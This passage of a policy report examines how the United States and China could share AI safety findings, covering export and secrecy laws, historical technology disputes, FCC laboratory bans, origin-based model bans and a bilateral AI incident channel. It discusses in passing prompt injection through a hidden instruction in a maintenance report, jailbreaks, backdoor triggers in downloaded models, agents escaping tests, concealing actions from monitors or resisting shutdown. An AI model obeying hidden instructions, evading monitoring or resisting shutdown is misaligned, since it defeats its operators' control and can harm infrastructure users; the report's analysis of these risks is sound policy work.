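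The ban was partial and temporary. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would get early access again, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would hold, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

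Britain could lobby for access because it is a close ally with a testing institute that American companies value. A Chinese laboratory has no comparable way to appeal. The episode also suggests that informal requests matter as much as written law, because the White House got the companies to wait without an export order.

### Chinese secrecy and data laws

A Chinese researcher faces different problems. Suppose an engineer at a Shanghai laboratory discovers that an AI agent used by several Chinese power companies will obey instructions hidden in a maintenance report. Foreign power companies use agents built on the same open-weight model, so a warning would help them.

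The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, may already cover her finding. Article 13 covers secrets in science and technology, the economy and national security if disclosing them could harm the country's security or interests. Article 64 also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if leaked. If a ministry commissioned her test, the report could fall into either category.

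The Data Security Law of 2021 controls the underlying data. Article 21 establishes a catalogue of "important data" and a stricter category of "core data", which covers national security and the lifelines of the economy. A company that wants to send important data abroad must apply to the CAC for a security assessment, under rules that Article 31 authorises. The official time limit is 45 working days from acceptance, and the regulator can extend it. That may be acceptable for a research paper, but it is too slow for a warning. In 2024 the regulator told companies that they need not treat data as important until officials have identified it as such, but officials would probably identify data about attacks on a power grid as important.

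Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. CAISI is neither, but it is part of the US Commerce Department, as is BIS, which investigates export violations. A Chinese lawyer would be right to worry that data given to CAISI might reach BIS.

China's Counter-Espionage Law poses the greatest risk to individuals. Since its revision in 2023, Article 4 has covered the illegal supply of "documents, data, materials or items" relating to national security, even if they are not state secrets. The law does not list what counts. In the spring of 2023, police raided Capvision, a consultancy that paid Chinese experts to answer clients' questions, and state television accused it of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. An AI researcher who explains a safety test to a visitor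 from Washington is doing something similar, although the researcher is probably not paid for it.

Foreign libraries can lose access to research for the same kind of reason. In March 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend access to some collections, including dissertations and conference papers. It cited the new rules on sending data abroad, and nobody had to show that any particular dissertation was dangerous.

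Some safety findings are still shared despite these laws. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its 2025 tests of Chinese and American models in English, including tests for biological risks, and Chinese researchers publish large amounts of AI safety work. There seems to be no public case of either country punishing someone for sharing an AI safety finding. The laws are more likely to limit sharing by making researchers cautious, since they may wait months for permission and take the whole risk themselves if they share without it.

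### What happened after the Long March failures

A better-documented case of the United States punishing companies for explaining a failure to China involves satellite launches. On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite from the American company Loral, veered off course and hit a hillside near the Xichang launch site about 22 seconds after lift-off. Chinese officials reported six deaths and 57 injuries. Thirteen months earlier, another Long March rocket had exploded with a Hughes satellite on board, and falling debris killed six people.

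Insurers wanted independent experts to check the Chinese investigation before covering further launches. Loral led the review committee, which included engineers from Hughes and from Europe. The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one of the pivoting frames that steady the rocket's guidance platform. The committee doubted that this explained the flight data and urged the investigators to examine a different frame, where they later found the fault.

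In May 1996 Loral's staff sent the committee's draft report to China before the State Department had approved it. The company called this a mistake and disclosed it to the government. Hughes had given the Chinese its own analysis of the 1995 explosion, including weaknesses in the rocket's nose cover, with a Commerce Department official's approval. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox later concluded that Commerce had no authority to approve this.

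The Cox Report, whose public version appeared in May 1999, found that Loral and Hughes had broken export law and that their advice had helped China make its rockets more reliable. Because the same Chinese organisations built rockets and ballistic missiles, the committee argued that the advice could also benefit the missiles. Scholars at Stanford replied in *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment* (1999) that the report overstated what China's missile programme had gained. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had since bought Hughes' satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

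The defence authorisation act for 1999, passed before the public report came out, moved commercial satellites to the munitions list on 15 March 1999. Section 1514 required a separate licence for any American who helped investigate a failed foreign launch, even if the government had already licensed the satellite's export. It also required defence officials to monitor the investigation. Under the State Department's rules, an engineer may need approval to give such help even if everything she says is already public, because the rules control the assistance itself.

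Exchanges of failure analysis with China then largely ended, mainly because there was soon nothing left to investigate together. American approvals for launches on Chinese rockets stopped, so the insurers and engineers who had asked for explanations were no longer involved. From 2005, China launched some European satellites built without controlled American parts.

The commercial damage to the United States is easier to show than any damage to safety. American satellite makers blamed the rules for lost sales, and in 2012 the defence and state departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to ordinary export controls. Those satellites returned to ordinary controls in 2014, but the ban on launching them in China remained.

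Long March rockets went from October 1996 to August 2009 without a launch failure. China evidently could find faults by itself once it had improved its methods. The 1996 review, the last exchange before the ban, may have been one of those improvements, and so may have done some of the good that later exchanges would have done. The launch record doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against any simple claim that cutting off failure analysis caused more accidents.

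The case for sharing advice on AI safeguards is stronger than it was for advice on launch failures, because safeguards can often reduce harm without adding much capability. Making a chatbot refuse to help hackers, for example, doesn't make it better at hacking. But nobody could help Chinese engineers protect the villagers near Xichang without improving the rocket for every purpose, including war. The harm from AI can also reach more places, since a hacker in a third country could use a badly protected Chinese model against an American hospital.

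### The end of the nuclear laboratory exchanges

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began an exchange programme with their Chinese counterparts in 1994. They worked on how to verify arms control agreements and protect nuclear material from theft, and in 1998 they demonstrated cameras, seals and other monitoring equipment at an institute near Beijing. Stolen plutonium would threaten both countries, and storing it more securely does not improve a warhead's performance.

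The programme collapsed in the same political crisis as the satellite work. The Cox Report accused China of stealing American warhead designs and described the laboratory exchanges as an opportunity for spies. In 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist suspected of passing secrets to China. The government charged him with 59 offences, none of them espionage. The exchanges had already stopped when he pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling restricted data.

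Work on protecting nuclear material resumed through other agencies in the following decade, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened in Beijing in 2016. Direct contact between the weapons laboratories does not seem to have recovered in the same way. It is unclear whether the pause allowed any material to go missing. A suspicion about warhead designs ended cooperation on locks and sensors. This suggests that a scandal over stolen model weights would probably interrupt even the most harmless exchanges between AI testers.

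### What a rival could do with a safety finding

Officials have good reasons to restrict some safety findings. The prompt that the CAISI tester wants to send to Beijing can be used in an attack until somebody fixes the weakness it exploits. Z.ai could use it to protect GLM's users, but an employee could also pass it to people who break into American networks. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a company might not be able to refuse a request for the prompt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty targets, partly by posing as security testers.

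Test methods can also help a rival make progress. A developer can use a good set of automatically scored hacking tasks to train a model, rewarding it each time it solves one. A biological test can reveal which steps in making a pathogen experts consider most difficult. An adversary can learn something about a government's fears just from a list of what that government measures.

The testers are attractive targets too. They may hold versions of several companies' models with the filters off, and those in government may have security clearances. They may also have notes on every weakness they have found, which a spy would probably value more than the published report. Each foreign partner adds people who could steal this material or lose it by accident.

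*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts these worries into four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. The paper gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, as an example of safety research that also made models more capable.

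They conclude that the most suitable areas for cooperation are mechanisms for verifying what AI developers are doing and shared protocols (agreed procedures for working safely). Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are much harder to share because they draw on national security information. There is a Cold War precedent for this approach. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

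The ranking is sensible, but Bucknall and colleagues set out to measure risks and left the particular benefits of each area to later work. A useful ranking needs to cover both, because two governments could follow their advice and exchange well-written procedures for years without ever telling each other about a dangerous weakness.

| Kind of safety information | What the other country gains | Main danger | What could usually cross the border |
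|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | It can repeat the test and find its own errors | Detailed tasks can train a dangerous model | Procedures, scoring rules and software settings, without the hazardous questions |
| Capability results | It learns what models may soon be able to do | Exact scores can reveal a secret threshold or a lead | Rounded scores with the test conditions |
| Safeguard weaknesses | It can close the same gap | Attackers can use the gap until then | The type of weakness and the repair, with the working prompt held back |
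| Incident reports | It learns what causes failures | Details may expose victims or company secrets | The cause and sequence of events, with names and network details removed |
| Urgent warnings | It has time to act | The warning may reveal how the sender knows | What to look for and how to limit the damage |

Findings in the same row can differ more in danger than findings in different rows. A method for checking whether a model counts tokens correctly is harmless, while one for checking whether it can improve a nerve agent is not. Safeguard weaknesses vary most. Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google an industry scheme for rating jailbreaks, which would help sort these weaknesses. It scores how much new ability a jailbreak provides, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it.

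Anthropic designed these scores to decide how fast a developer should respond, but they would also help a developer decide whether to share a finding. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on new ability, since much weaker models could do the same, so telling Moonshot about it would have carried little risk. Sending a prompt that opened up every kind of attack and that nobody else was likely to discover would be far more dangerous. But if attackers were already using that prompt, secrecy would mostly keep the information from defenders.

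The answer also depends on timing. Once the American developer has blocked the prompt, the main remaining danger is to users of other models with the same weakness, so the developers of those models need to know about it. The CAISSI tester could reasonably wait two weeks for the repair and then send Z.ai a description of the weakness. A standing export exemption for such reports, similar to the existing one for software flaws, would let her do this without a licence for each message. She would still need the American company's consent and would have to remove any classified information.

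Intelligence agencies already share parts of secret reports by writing "tearline" versions, which leave out sources and methods so that people without clearance can read the rest. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow, even though the two governments were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings of attacks as blackmail. Three days later, about two weeks after the American warning, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall in the city.

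## Excluding the other country's laboratories, experts and products

Even when the law allows a safety finding to be shared between the United States and China, the recipients have to decide whether to believe it. They can check whether the laboratory is competent and whether someone else can get the same result, or they can go by the nationality of whoever produced it. Judging by nationality is quicker and sometimes safer, but it rejects good results along with bad ones. It also ends the routine dealings through which engineers in the two countries learn how the other side works.

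### From competence to ownership

If an American company has a wireless speaker made in Shenzhen, it needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, before selling the speaker in the United States. A laboratory measures the radio signals to check that they won't interfere with other equipment. A private certification body reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to approve the speaker. It then sends the evidence to the FCC, which publishes whatever is not confidential.

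For years, a laboratory that tested devices for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) only had to show that its tests were accurate, and its ownership did not matter, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices*. That changed on 22 May 2025 with the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), which bars any laboratory, certifier or accreditation body that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers foreign adversary governments, including China's, and companies on several federal lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A 10% stake counts as ownership, and laboratories have to report every holding of 5% or more. The rules apply wherever the laboratory is located, so a laboratory in Germany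 would lose its recognition if a Chinese state company bought 10% of it.

By the end of April 2026 the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories. FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), the second order in the series, names them and gives foreign adversary ownership, control or direction as the reason. (It lists one company, KSIGN of Guangdong, twice, so the number of separate laboratories may be 22.)

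The list includes CAICT, which runs one of China's main AI safety benchmarks, and a Guangzhou branch of CESI, which helped write the testing standard for chatbots. It also includes a vehicle-technology unit of CQC, which certifies washing machines. Three others are joint ventures between CCIC, a state-owned Chinese inspection group, and foreign safety companies: UL from the United States, CSA from Canada and TÜV Rheinland from Germany.

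The FCC's rules do not apply to AI testing. But if the United States used the same ownership test for AI, it would exclude most of the Chinese institutions with which CAISI could usefully compare results, because the Chinese state owns or backs nearly all of them.

### From ownership to location

The 2025 rules did not exclude privately owned Chinese laboratories, which did much of the testing. At the time, the FCC estimated that about 75% of newly certified devices were tested in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification*. On 29 October 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously to exclude these laboratories as well. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, puts their share at more than 82% of new devices approved in 2025. Laboratories in the United States tested about 4%, according to The Straits Times'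 *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*.

From 1 December 2028, under a new reciprocity criterion, the FCC will reject tests done in any economy that has no agreement to treat American laboratories equally. Even an American-owned laboratory in Shenzhen with a perfect record will therefore lose its recognition. The FCC presents this as a return to an older policy, since until 2015 it accepted only laboratories in the United States or in countries with mutual recognition agreements (FCC 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in a submission that without such an agreement the United States has less oversight, weaker enforcement and worse market access for its own laboratories (FDD 2026).

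China's commerce ministry answered the next day that it had repeatedly proposed talks on mutual recognition and that the American side had responded negatively, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry's Chinese-language statement adds that China has already taken countermeasures against earlier FCC restrictions, but doesn't name them. The two governments could in principle solve this problem by signing a mutual recognition agreement, but the 2025 rules would still exclude the state-owned laboratories.

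The FCC had alternatives to the location rule. SGS, a testing company, suggested that the commission itself select applications for audit, which would have kept the focus on whether the test results were right. The Consumer Technology Association wanted it to investigate any certifier that approved products without proper testing. The commission had also suggested a fee of perhaps $20,000, or a longer wait, for each device tested in a country without an agreement. The FCC did order stronger checks on products already on sale, but it added the location rule anyway.

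### What leaves with the laboratories

American accreditors have been checking Chinese laboratories for years. The FCC recognises three US bodies that can accredit laboratories in China, and one of them, the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, belongs to NIST, CAISSI's parent. Each laboratory needs a reassessment at least every two years, so American assessors have had a regular reason to look at how Chinese engineers calibrate their equipment and write up their results, and the engineers could ask them about unclear procedures. The FCC programme will stop providing that reason in December 2028.

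At present, a reviewer in another country also provides an independent check on every Chinese laboratory's measurements, because all 39 certifiers are in the United States or partner countries. After 2028, the laboratory and the reviewer will more often be in the same country. They will sometimes belong to the same company, because the FCC has decided for now not to stop certifiers from reviewing their sister laboratories' work.

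For radio equipment, the loss to safety is probably small. The test methods are mature and largely public, and anyone who doubts a result can buy the device and measure it again. The main effects will be expense and delay while most of the world's testing capacity for American devices moves or is replaced. AI testing is much younger, and much of the know-how is still in people's heads or in unpublished settings. The institutes in the joint exercises could explain their different scores only by exchanging such details. Cutting off this contact would do more damage than excluding radio laboratories.

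### A secret cipher for Wi-Fi

China tried something similar with a technical standard for Wi-Fi. Researchers had broken WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, in 2001, so the security problem was real. China developed its own system, WAPI, and in May 2003 the government issued it as a mandatory standard for all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country, starting that December, with a transition period until June 2004.

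WAPI relied on a secret cipher called SMS4, which the government gave only to selected Chinese companies, eleven at first. An American chipmaker would have had to work through one of them, and so show its designs to a possible competitor. The FCC now makes much the same complaint about Chinese laboratories, which see new products months before they go on sale.

Intel and Broadcom said they would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply with the rule. In March 2004 the US secretary of state, commerce secretary and trade representative wrote jointly to the Chinese government. In April, at trade talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the rule indefinitely.

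China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt WAPI as an international standard. WAPI was competing with 802.11i, a new security standard from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Some Chinese experts could not get visas for a meeting in Florida in November 2004, and the Chinese delegation walked out of another in Frankfurt the following February. China finally published SMS4 in January 2006. Two months later, the ISO's members approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI.

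The cipher itself seems to have been good. Cryptographers have been attacking it since 2006 without finding a practical way to break the full version, and in 2021, under the name SM4, it became part of an international encryption standard. But while it was secret, nobody abroad had any reason to trust it. The classified American benchmark for hacking ability has the same problem. It may be excellent, but a Chinese official who hears that a model fell below its threshold can't judge the benchmark's quality. The American secrecy is easier to defend, though, because publishing a benchmark can ruin it, while a good cipher stays secure when everybody knows how it works.

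The openly developed 802.11i standard also had a serious flaw, which the Belgian researcher Mathy Vanhoef found in 2017, thirteen years after the standard was completed. Because products everywhere used the same public standard, one warning was relevant to all their makers, including those in China and the United States.

### How the 3G split healed

Mobile phone standards were split for longer. In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union accepted a Chinese design, TD-SCDMA, as one of several standards for third-generation (3G) networks. In January 2009 the Chinese government assigned a different standard to each of the three national operators, giving TD-SCDMA to the largest, China Mobile. TD-SCDMA went on to serve nearly 200 million customers, but hardly any foreign operator wanted it. Nemko Digital's *Why the US-China AI Standards Competition Matters for Your Business* (2026) calls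 it "an expensive dead end".

The two sides returned to a shared standard with 4G. That standard, LTE, has one mode that sends and receives on separate frequencies and another that alternates between sending and receiving on a single frequency, as TD-SCDMA had done. Both modes belong to the same family of specifications, so one chip could support both without much difficulty. China licensed its operators to use the single-frequency mode in December 2013. 5G had a single worldwide standard from the start, with large contributions from Chinese, American and European companies.

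So a technical split can end, although this one took well over a decade, which is a very long time in AI. Two things helped end it that AI testing may lack. First, the engineers kept meeting. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, had included the Chinese design in its own specifications since 2001, so people who disagreed about 3G were already working together when they designed 4G. Second, customers dislike phones that don't work abroad, and chipmakers would much rather design one chip than two. Chatbots don't have to connect to foreign chatbots. If American and Chinese safety tests stay incompatible, a developer pays for both sets and most of its customers never notice.

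### Engineers who were afraid to talk

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List. American companies supplying Huawei then faced the same licensing rule that now covers Z.ai. Huawei was also one of the most active participants in the meetings where 5G standards are written.

Engineers at such meetings spend much of their time explaining things. One proposes a method, another asks why it drops calls, and the first describes how her company's chip handles the problem. If a Huawei employee is listening and the detail is unpublished, the explanation could count as an illegal export. Lawyers couldn't say exactly what was prohibited, so some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. The order didn't stop Huawei's engineers from attending, and they continued to take part. As a result, Huawei gained influence over 5G,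 although the order was meant to weaken the company.

The confusion spread to academic work. Later that month the IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE reversed itself within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified that the rules did not require the restriction.

Commerce took more than three years to fix the problem. In June 2020 it allowed American companies to share ordinary technology with Huawei without a licence in order to develop a standard in a recognised standards organisation, as long as the organisation meant to publish the standard. But the rule covered only Huawei and its listed affiliates, so an engineer still had to know whether anyone at a meeting worked for another company on the Entity List. In September 2022 Commerce extended the exemption to everyone on the list and added software and some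 encryption technology.

The harm in between is hard to measure. Most of the evidence comes from American companies and trade groups, which had an interest in looser rules, and 3GPP kept publishing new versions of the 5G standard on a fairly normal schedule. But the Commerce Department amended its own rule twice, which suggests it thought the problem was real.

Z.ai is on the Entity List, but under the 2022 exemption an American engineer could probably explain an ordinary test method to its staff at an ISO/IEC committee meeting, as long as the aim was a published standard. The exemption wouldn't cover a CAISI tester who wanted to warn Z.ai about a working jailbreak, because she wouldn't be developing a standard.

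### Banning models by where they come from

The US Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese AI models from their systems, according to MacCarthy, and some state attorneys general want Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, as it did with TikTok. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would ban Chinese open-weight models from all government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. The bill has gone to the House oversight committee.

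The software provision follows the same logic as a July 2026 order on electronics, in which the FCC refused approval to devices that contain certain components from companies whose own devices it would refuse. An AI model's origin is easier to hide than that of a circuit board, which can usually be traced to its manufacturer. A start-up can download Alibaba's Qwen, train it further on legal documents and sell the result under an American name. Chinese models are already common in American products. MacCarthy's examples include Airbnb's customer service, the search company Perplexity and the legal software company Harvey. A supplier that wanted government customers would have to identify the model behind every AI tool it used.

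As reported, none of these measures depends on a model's test results. GLM-5.2 would face the same ban as the DeepSeek models of 2025, although those were much easier to hijack. A Chinese developer that fixed every fault in an American report would still gain no business from these customers.

China excludes American models too, mostly at the registration stage. In a 2024 technical document, TC260 told companies that build a public service on someone else's model to choose one already registered with the authorities. MacCarthy writes that China has approved no American model. A start-up in Chengdu that built its chatbot on a foreign model would therefore risk its filing, however safe the model was. The American companies also officially refuse Chinese users. Many Chinese researchers get around both obstacles through foreign proxy services, and the authorities have mostly tolerated this. MacCarthy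 reports that officials more recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in them allowed American surveillance.

These bans reduce how much safety information is produced, as well as how much is shared. A company that uses a model every day finds failures that no laboratory thought to test for, and it has a reason to report them to the developer. Developers also pay more attention to complaints from a country where they have customers. Moonshot, for example, now has some commercial reason to respond to a bad American assessment of its Kimi models, and it would have less if American companies could not use them.

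A ban limited to government devices would do relatively little harm, since private users and universities could keep finding faults. But government researchers would need an exemption, or CAISSI could be unable to run the models it is supposed to examine. Congress included an exemption for security research when it banned TikTok from federal devices in 2022. MacCarthy lists several legal routes to wider bans, identified by the analyst Paul Triolo, including emergency economic powers and restrictions on critical infrastructure.

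### A certificate before hosting

MacCarthy proposes safety-testing foreign models instead of excluding them because of their origin. Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or through a cloud company. The United States could require these distributors to make sure a foreign open model had passed specific American safety certifications before they hosted it. The authorised auditors in his wider scheme would issue the certificates, and they would test American models too.

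Letting Chinese developers apply for American certification would be better for safety information than a ban. A developer could enter the American market by passing, and would learn something about its model if it failed. Each application would also produce a test record that the developer could take back to China.

The main practical problem is that no such certificate currently exists. A hosting requirement that took effect before anyone had written the standards and authorised the auditors would amount to a ban. Even with auditors in place, somebody would have to pay them. A company as large as Alibaba could afford to, but a university group in Beijing that gives its model away might not bother to seek certification.

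Hosting sites would also have to decide what counts as a new model. Users constantly upload altered versions of popular models, including versions trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Certifying only the originals would miss some of the most dangerous files, but there are too many altered versions to certify each one. A determined user could also download an uncertified model from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The requirement would mainly affect law-abiding companies, which are probably the users least likely to misuse a model.

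The rule could also shut out independent testers, the people most likely to find faults in uncertified models. An American researcher would still need to download these models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, perhaps from a restricted area of the site.

### Where the security case holds

The FCC's orders contain most of the good arguments for exclusion. Test laboratories see products before rivals do. Beijing can pressure a laboratory through its ownership of the company or its power over the staff, and no technical inspection would reveal this. American regulators also find it hard to make a company in China answer questions. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum penalty against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, over false statements in an application. The agency complains that foreign companies have used the treaty on delivering legal papers abroad to avoid accountability.

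In January 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its acceptance of some Chinese laboratories, citing China's lack of independent oversight and of real protection for whistleblowers. This is a serious objection to relying on accreditation alone, because an assessor who visits every two years depends on someone inside the laboratory being willing to report what happens between visits.

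Other evidence is weaker. To illustrate the danger of theft, the FCC's 2026 order describes how quickly Huawei, Oppo and Vivo imitated the iPhone X. But by April 2018, when Apple's executives noticed the copies, the phone had been on sale for months and any competitor could have bought one. The example includes no evidence that a laboratory leaked anything.

How far these arguments apply to AI depends on what the outsider gets to handle and whether anyone else can check the work.

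| Chinese involvement | What could go wrong | Can others check? | Case for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory tests an unreleased, closed American model | Theft of the model or of its known weaknesses | Only testers with the same access | Strong |
| A US agency sends its documents to a model hosted in China | The Chinese state reads them | Hardly | Strong |
| A US agency runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | Partly, because tests can miss a trigger | Fairly strong for sensitive work |
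| A laboratory publishes test results for an open-weight model | The results are wrong or selective | Yes, by running the tests again | Weak |
| An engineer joins a discussion of general test methods | Somebody says too much | Yes, the method can stand on its own merits | Weak |

People debating bans often overlook the difference between the second and third rows. A downloaded model is a file of numbers and cannot send anything to Beijing by itself, although the software around it could, especially if the agency lets the model browse the web or write code. Using such a model to sort public comments on a parking scheme is much less risky than using it to defend a power station. A ban by country of origin treats both uses the same. That makes it easy to enforce, which is an advantage in a government with millions of devices and few people who can test a model.

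Trust in the laboratory matters less for the last two rows. If CAICT reported that an American open-weight model would help with an attack on a hospital network, and published its prompts and settings, CAISI could run the test itself and might find the result correct even if the report was politically motivated.

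## Warning the other country about AI incidents

Officials can wait for another laboratory to repeat a test before they rely on the result, but an urgent warning leaves no time for that. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and started breaking into Chinese computers, officials in Beijing would need to hear about it within hours and decide quickly whether to believe it. The two governments agreed on an incident channel for such warnings in September 2026, but by late November they had not explained which incidents would call for a warning or who would answer one.

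### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The channel grew out of a vaguer promise to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, which China confirmed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) finds that the two governments described the visit as a whole quite differently, with Washington presenting a package of practical deals and Beijing a doctrine of "strategic stability".

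By July, intellectual property and the risks of frontier models were expected to be near the top of the agenda for President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the AI race. President Trump, by contrast, said sharing was limited because the United States was ahead and had no reason to "open it up".

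The first AI dialogue took place in September, shortly before the summit, during the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the dialogue was "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue.

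After the summit, the two governments published nearly identical accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote that the countries had established the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident, names an office or sets a time limit for a warning.

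The difference in names is mostly cosmetic. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could cause problems later if Congress legally defines "super intelligence" to cover fewer systems than the Chinese term does.

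In his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This was more ambitious than the September texts, in which the two governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits. He also warned that the two governments' interests would not always coincide, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

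The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but the White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. An official who received an alert would have trouble relying on an unwritten understanding.

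United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and there is no public sign that the incident channel works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

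### What a warning needs

The two countries can already telephone each other. A useful warning also depends on arrangements that have to exist before the call.

Somebody first has to notice the incident, which may be difficult if an AI agent is concealing its actions. The voluntary guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 contains ten practices, which National Law Review describes in detail. The guidance recommends that laboratories monitor the model, the software around it and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring systems. It also recommends "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, laboratories should preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and tamper-resistant logs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

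An American warning system could also use the guidance's term "SI control incident". The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits. These limits can be stated or implied, but they must be meant to define the task or keep humans in charge. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

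The guidance counts an AI system's action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it. If a power company's AI agent obeys a command that a hacker has hidden in a maintenance report, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions. The event could still be a cybersecurity incident, which other rules cover, but it would not be a control incident. A channel that accepted only control incidents would therefore exclude the attack, even if it caused the same blackout as a control incident.

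The laboratory then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under the American guidance, reporting control incidents to CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary.

China has a stricter rule for cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour of discovering them, and most other network operators within four hours. The rule covers events that harm networks, information systems or data, so a Chinese company would have to report such an incident if an AI agent damaged its network. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory would have to report damage that its own agent did to a network abroad. No published Chinese rule seems to define an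 AI control incident or a near-miss in the American sense, although TC260's Framework 3.0 discusses models that resisted shutdown.

The two governments also need a shared threshold, or one may stay silent about an event that the other considers an emergency. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These two descriptions would lead to different decisions about when to warn the other country.

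| Event | US definition of a control incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test and breaks into a foreign website, but does little damage | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network by accident and shuts it down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction and shuts down the same hospital | No | Perhaps | Probably |
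| An agent makes a large unauthorised payment in its own country | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Monitors stop an agent just before it leaves the laboratory | Near-miss | No | No |

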